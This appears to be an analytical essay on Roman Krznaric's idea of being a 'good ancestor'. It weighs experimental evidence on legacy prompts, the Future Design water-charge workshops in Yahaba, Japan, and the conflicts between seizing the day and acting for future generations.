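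The essay writers gave an average of $3.34, compared with $2.31 in the comparison group (*d* = 0.34). They also expressed stronger intentions to act on climate change (*d* = 0.36) and slightly stronger beliefs about it (*d* = 0.23). These are modest effects from an essay that took six and a half minutes. The main weakness is that the comparison group wrote nothing, so the benefit might have come from writing about oneself, or from describing one's good deeds for a few minutes.

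Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025) addressed part of this problem in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*. In four preregistered studies with 3,656 people in total, they tested whether thinking about legacy would lead people to give money to wider causes instead of their families. Krznaric raised a similar concern on Two Pages with MBS, where he described the kind of British aristocrat whose only long-term thought is to pass the manor house on to the children.

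The British Psychological Society's *Could reminding the rich of their legacy encourage charitable giving?* (2024) describes a study in which 1,524 parents divided an imaginary $100,000 among their grandchildren's education, their children's inheritance, cancer research and scholarships. Those who had first written about their lasting impact gave more to the research and scholarships than those who had written about their future selves, about how others saw them, or about nothing. In another study, with 486 people, 23 per cent of the legacy group pledged money to a real charity, compared with 15 per cent of the others. People also favoured charity over their "children's future" when the money was a real bonus of only a dollar.

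Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, calls the effect small to medium in Manne (2023), *Study reveals how to unlock ‘Andrew Carnegie Effect’ to address societal issues*. People may not pay what they pledge, and scholarships and cancer research may mostly help people who are already alive. Paek and colleagues show that concern can spread beyond the family, but not how far into the future it reaches.

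Krznaric defines a legacy mindset in terms of being remembered, which may not be the most useful part of a legacy. In *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, Zha, Li and Zhang (2026) separated the wish to have an impact from the wish for a good reputation. They assigned 230 people in China either to write about one of these wishes or to be in a comparison group. Each person then received ten tokens and decided how many to put into a "forest" account shared with two virtual players, keeping the rest. If the three contributed at least 15 tokens in total, a future generation of players would receive resources and could continue the game. The comparison group gave 5.67 tokens on average, the reputation group 6.01 and the impact group 6.48. Only the impact group gave significantly more than the comparison group.

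The two versions of the birthday exercise differ in just this way. On the hillside, Krznaric had to imagine what his daughter would say about him, which concerns his reputation. In the version he gave Darmody, his daughter wonders what her baby great-grandchild will need, which leads him from "personal legacy to transcendent legacy". The experiment by Zha and colleagues favours the second version, but only weakly, because a rough calculation from their averages puts the gap between the reputation and impact groups just short of statistical significance. The players were also anonymous, so they had no reputation to gain. Politicians do, so the first version might work better on them than on players in an online game.

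Questions about legacy have stronger evidence behind them than reminders of death. The samples are larger, the results are more consistent, and Paek and colleagues compared their question with other writing tasks. Researchers measured the effects within a single session, so it is unclear whether the effects would last. *Mortality salience and helping intentions*, a 2025 study, leaves the same uncertainty about reminders of death. Asking the good-ancestor question every day, as Krznaric suggests, is a sensible response, but repetition can also make a question less effective.

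This result complicates the link between the books because the more effective prompt depends less on the thought of dying, which was Krznaric's main route to *carpe diem*. A legacy does imply a death, but people can write about what they will teach their grandchildren without dwelling on dying. The experiments also measured money, opinions and intentions, but not whether anyone lived more fully as a result.

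Goya-Tocchetto, Paek and Wade-Benzoni (2026) offer a theory in *From Telling a Life Story to Creating One* that would connect the two aims. They argue that prompting people to think about their legacy can lead them to build one, and that this can make their own lives more meaningful and satisfying. If they are right, Watanabe's happiness on the swing came from building the playground, and he could have felt it years earlier without the diagnosis.

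## Acting now for future people, and where the conflict remains

Some long-term goals depend on opportunities that will not last. Anyone who wants the people of 2200 to have a Greenland ice sheet must act while there is still enough ice to save, so for this goal a good ancestor has to seize the day. This argument relies less on psychology than the ones about self-control and death, because the deadline doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

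Krznaric made part of this argument in April 2017, when he told readers of Prospect that political *carpe diem* included "mobilising a social movement to tackle climate change", but he did not mention future generations there. By 2020 he was calling people who campaign on their behalf "time rebels". Talking to Mason, he applied the term to the climate activist Greta Thunberg, Black Lives Matter, his own eleven-year-old twins, and Our Children's Trust, an American organisation that goes to court for the right of present and future generations to a healthy atmosphere.

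In the same interview he spoke of a "paradoxical urgency", saying that people need long-term thinking immediately to deal with ecological damage, dangerous technologies and the next pandemic. He added that campaigners have to "play the long game". British women, for example, set up their first suffrage organisation in 1867 and waited more than fifty years for the vote. The two remarks are compatible because a campaign can last decades and still depend on what its members do in a particular week.

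London's sewers illustrate the link between acting now and helping future people better than most protests do. In 1858, the smell of raw sewage in the Thames became so bad that Parliament passed emergency legislation. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette then built sewers that still serve the city, and Krznaric says he was planning at least a hundred years ahead. The MPs could have acted only to end the smell, but Bazalgette used their alarm to help people born a century later.

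However, people who agree that a deadline is close can still disagree about what to do. Engineers who want to cool the planet artificially can also argue that time is running out, but Krznaric opposes them because an experiment on the whole climate might stop the Asian monsoon.

Novara Media introduced its 2022 interview, *How to Be a Good Ancestor*, by asking how people can reconcile immediate action with "the long view of all human life", and how they can seize the day together. Krznaric had addressed this tension a year earlier, when Manouvrier asked him in *Think long term, act short term* how to weigh the unborn against people with pressing needs. He said he saw no "ultimate conflict" between old and young, because everyone needs a sustainable world, though he granted that pensions and mass unemployment called for short-term answers. After *History for Tomorrow* came out in 2024, the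 podcast Upstream introduced him as someone still asking how to be a good ancestor, and what the past can teach people who have to act in the present.

### Water bills in Yahaba

Krznaric often illustrates long-term decision-making with Future Design, a method the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed. Some residents of a town discuss its plans as themselves, while others speak as people living there decades later. Krznaric told Manouvrier that in Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, residents using this method agreed to a 6 per cent rise in water charges. He told Darmody that those speaking for the present had refused to pay more, while those imagining themselves in 2060 were willing to.

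The town's own account is more complicated. Ritsuji Yoshioka, a Yahaba official, described the workshops in a 2019 article for the Japan Economic Foundation. The waterworks dated from 1966 and the pipes were wearing out. The town asked 1,000 residents what they wanted, and 954 answered, broadly asking for lower bills and safe, good-tasting water. It then recruited volunteers, the "waterworks supporters", who toured purification plants and studied what would happen if the pipes failed. After several sessions they recommended adding ¥200 (roughly £1.40) to water charges to build a reserve for the future.

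They did this as themselves, before anyone asked them to speak for the people of 2060. As early as 2015, according to Japan for Sustainability, the volunteers were saying that "our generation must also pay the costs". If the usual bill was about ¥3,300, ¥200 would be 6 per cent of it, so Krznaric may have had this proposal in mind. The researchers' papers discussed below do not give his 6 per cent figure.

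Others give the role-play more credit. The Future Design Research Center reports that citizens proposed a rise in water charges after a Future Design session, and the town carried it out. Saijo tells a similar story in *"Long-Term Thinking" Will Change the Future* (Uno, Krznaric and colleagues, 2022). There may have been two proposals. Either way, Krznaric's contrast is too sharp, because people speaking for the present agreed to pay once they knew the state of the pipes.

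Current customers pay the surcharge, and a flat ¥200 takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. Yoshioka admits that the surcharge would replace only a few hundred metres of pipe. It benefits whoever is using the water when the old pipes would have burst, including many of the people paying now. A resident who was thirty in 2019 will be seventy-one in 2060, so part of the sacrifice is saving for one's own old age.

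According to Yoshioka, the 2060 role broadened the discussion. Participants talked about how to fund the replacement of pipes in 70-year cycles, and brought up road repairs, which he had not heard in ordinary workshops. In *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* (2019), Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues studied 26 Yahaba residents who discussed public housing and facilities over three sessions in 2017. The residents spoke first as themselves, then as citizens of 2050 wearing festival coats, and finally from whichever viewpoint they liked. Hara and colleagues report a clear shift in perspective. But everyone took the roles in the same order, so some of the change may have come from having a month to think.

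*Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger survey, with 696 replies from the city of Suita, in which people answered as themselves and then as residents of 2050 looking back. The average answer on whether it was acceptable to pay more for water moved from "not sure" to about halfway towards "yes, probably". The 201 people who named an amount both times accepted an average rise of 29.8 per cent as themselves and 32.9 per cent as people of 2050, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

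So the role made people more favourable to the idea of paying but did not clearly make them offer more. Someone speaking for 2050 is also imagining spending other people's money. A laboratory game tested the method with real payments by having groups of three choose between a selfish option and one that left more for later groups. According to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, 28 per cent of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 per cent of groups in which someone represented future generations. This is better evidence that the role can change what people give up, though the later groups were other players, not people of the next century.

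### Hungry children, privilege and bad ancestors

A friend of Krznaric's who runs a large children's charity read *The Good Ancestor* in manuscript and objected. As Krznaric recalled on Two Pages with MBS, the friend said that 150 million children were dying of malnutrition while Krznaric was telling him to think a hundred or a thousand years ahead. (Malnutrition has stunted the growth of roughly that many young children, but far fewer die of it.) Krznaric admitted that there was "a moral dilemma", but replied that he wanted the next century's children to be heard, not favoured over today's. He added that the two groups' interests overlap, because a country that educates its children benefits for decades. The charity later quoted his book in a report that made this case.

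The needs of present and future people overlap in places, which narrows the conflict but does not remove it. A safe store for nuclear waste does nothing for a child who is hungry today. Giving future people a hearing also does not settle how much they should get. Krznaric's own figures imply about 900 future people for each person now alive, so today's children would lose almost every time if everyone counted equally, while future people could lose every time if they got only a hearing. He uses the huge numbers to show why the future matters, then sets them aside when he answers his friend. Setting them aside is humane, but it does not resolve the dilemma.

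Krznaric worried early on that long-term thinking might be a pastime for the white middle class. He now says he found no direct link between wealth and long-term thinking. The Haudenosaunee of North America, whom outsiders call the Iroquois, are not rich but have a tradition of considering the seventh generation. The Māori idea of *whakapapa* places everyone in a chain of life from the distant past into the distant future. He adds that a refugee crossing the Mediterranean with a child in her arms is risking everything for an outcome that may be decades away.

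These examples refute the claim that only comfortable people can think far ahead, but they don't show that it is fair to make poor people pay for long-term projects. The refugee is also an imperfect example, because she is thinking about her own child, and in the same answer Krznaric describes his refugee father as "living in the now". The objection would be much weaker if the rich paid for most long-term projects, and whether they do depends more on taxes than on how far ahead people think.

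In *Book Review*, written for a British general practitioners' site, Jones (2020) called the book excellent and surprisingly uplifting but feared that it would mainly reach people who already agreed with it. The book does at least have a Japanese translation, by the Buddhist monk Shokei Matsumoto. He tells Uno and colleagues that the graves and small shrines on Japanese streets already remind people of a life longer than their own.

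Krznaric concedes that long-term planning can also serve evil or greedy aims, as when North Korea's ruling family plans carefully for its own succession. He judges a long-term project by whether it helps people thrive within the limits of one planet. He took the idea from the biologist Janine Benyus, who observes that species last for thousands of generations by looking after the place that will look after their offspring.

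A bank that gets rich on oil for fifty years fails the test of one-planet living, but some tyrants could pass it, because a poor dictatorship might use less than its share of the planet's resources. Krznaric seems aware of this, since he told Mason that long-term plans must also be just between generations. One-planet living is therefore best understood as a minimum, and most of the moral judgment of a plan depends on whether it is just.

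### Flights, maintenance and a fixed budget

Suppose someone flies across the world to see a glacier before it melts. On the most common meaning of *carpe diem*, she should go, because the chance is disappearing. But her flight helps to melt the ice, so the disappearing chance gives her a reason to do something harmful. Since Krznaric objects to air-freighted beans, it would be odd for him to approve of her flight.

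His one-planet test gives a rough answer. He says humanity uses the resources of 1.6 Earths each year, so the average person's footprint would have to fall by 37.5 per cent to fit within the resources of one. People who fly long-haul for pleasure mostly have footprints well above the average and would have to cut more. An otherwise frugal person might have room for one such flight, but not for regular ones. Seizing the day does conflict with thinking long term here, and a good ancestor will sometimes have to give up the trip to see the glacier.

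Maintenance conflicts with spontaneity in a different way. Krznaric helped to look after the White Horse of Uffington, a figure about 3,000 years old on an English hillside. Every year people have to weed it and hammer in fresh chalk, which he compared to being immersed in a piece of art. The horse survives because somebody turns up every year, though nobody has to give up a spontaneous life to spend one day chalking. If everyone waited until they felt like doing it, grass would cover the horse. A town can solve this problem for its water pipes by paying people to maintain them, so that other residents pay a water bill and remain free to be spontaneous.

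Krznaric's favourite corporate example of cathedral thinking is the Danish energy company now called Ørsted. Around 2008 it decided to go from 85 per cent fossil fuels and 15 per cent renewables to the reverse within thirty years. Krznaric says it took about ten, after many arguments and the sacking of its chief executive. The change is an impressive example of starting early, but its speed makes it a weaker example of work that outlives the people who begin it.

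The conflict is hardest to resolve when a public budget is fixed. A government with £100 million left to spend might have to choose between feeding children this year and building a flood barrier that nobody will need until 2090. Krznaric's proposals mostly concern who should take part in the decision. He favours citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lottery, and officials such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who examines the later effects of policies but, as Jones notes, cannot strike them down. A fair debate could still end with all the money going to the children or all of it going to the barrier.

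Krznaric also shortens the horizon when he talks about government. He told Uno and colleagues that thirty years was a pragmatic period to consider because it is longer than most political careers. Many of the people who pay for a project will live to benefit from it within thirty years, so the conflict between the living and the unborn becomes much milder. This is largely because a thirty-year horizon leaves out most of the unborn, as well as projects like the flood barrier.

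Legal rights for future people would go further. Krznaric cites a 1993 case in the Philippines in which a lawyer named Oposa sued the government on behalf of 43 children over licences to fell old forests, and won. Rights like these could prohibit some irreversible damage before anyone decides how to divide the money. They would still burden some living people, including loggers who need the work.

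### Whether the present needs the future

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers an independent reason to think that living well today depends on future people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living to a normal old age, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be horrified and lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have little reason to begin work that might take fifty years.

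Some of that horror would be grief for friends and children who would die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody has to die early. He argues that people would still lose confidence in many of their activities, perhaps even in reading and music. If he is right, people who live for today depend, without noticing it, on humanity having a future. Another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, replied in Scheffler's book that music and friendship could matter just as much without successors. Mason mentioned the film of James's novel to Krznaric, who did not take up the argument.

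Scheffler's argument weakens the idea that caring about the future is pure sacrifice. But it shows at most that people need successors, and someone could be content with successors who were hot, poor and short of water. So it gives the glacier tourist a reason to want humanity to continue, but little reason to skip the trip.

In *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*, Fisher (2023) makes a more personal case. After his daughter was born in 2013, he realised that she could live to see 2100. He says that thinking so far ahead has made him "more present-minded", and that it consoled him when he lost a baby son. He also attended a ceremony of the Future Library, an art project near Oslo to which one writer a year gives a manuscript that nobody will read until 2114. Nobody he met there seemed to regard it as a sacrifice.

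This is one man's testimony, and spending a Sunday morning in a Norwegian forest is not very demanding. At one workshop in Yahaba, residents took on the slightly more demanding task of speaking for future generations. About six months later, they told interviewers that they felt no conflict between that role and their ordinary selves, and that they had found it satisfying.

Fisher also describes a custom that the researcher Cecil Abungu found among the Meru people of Kenya. Every year young Meru men raided a neighbouring community's cattle, partly from need and partly for fun. They understood that they should leave some animals behind, so that the next generation could go raiding too and win the same praise. (Fisher does not record what the neighbours thought.)
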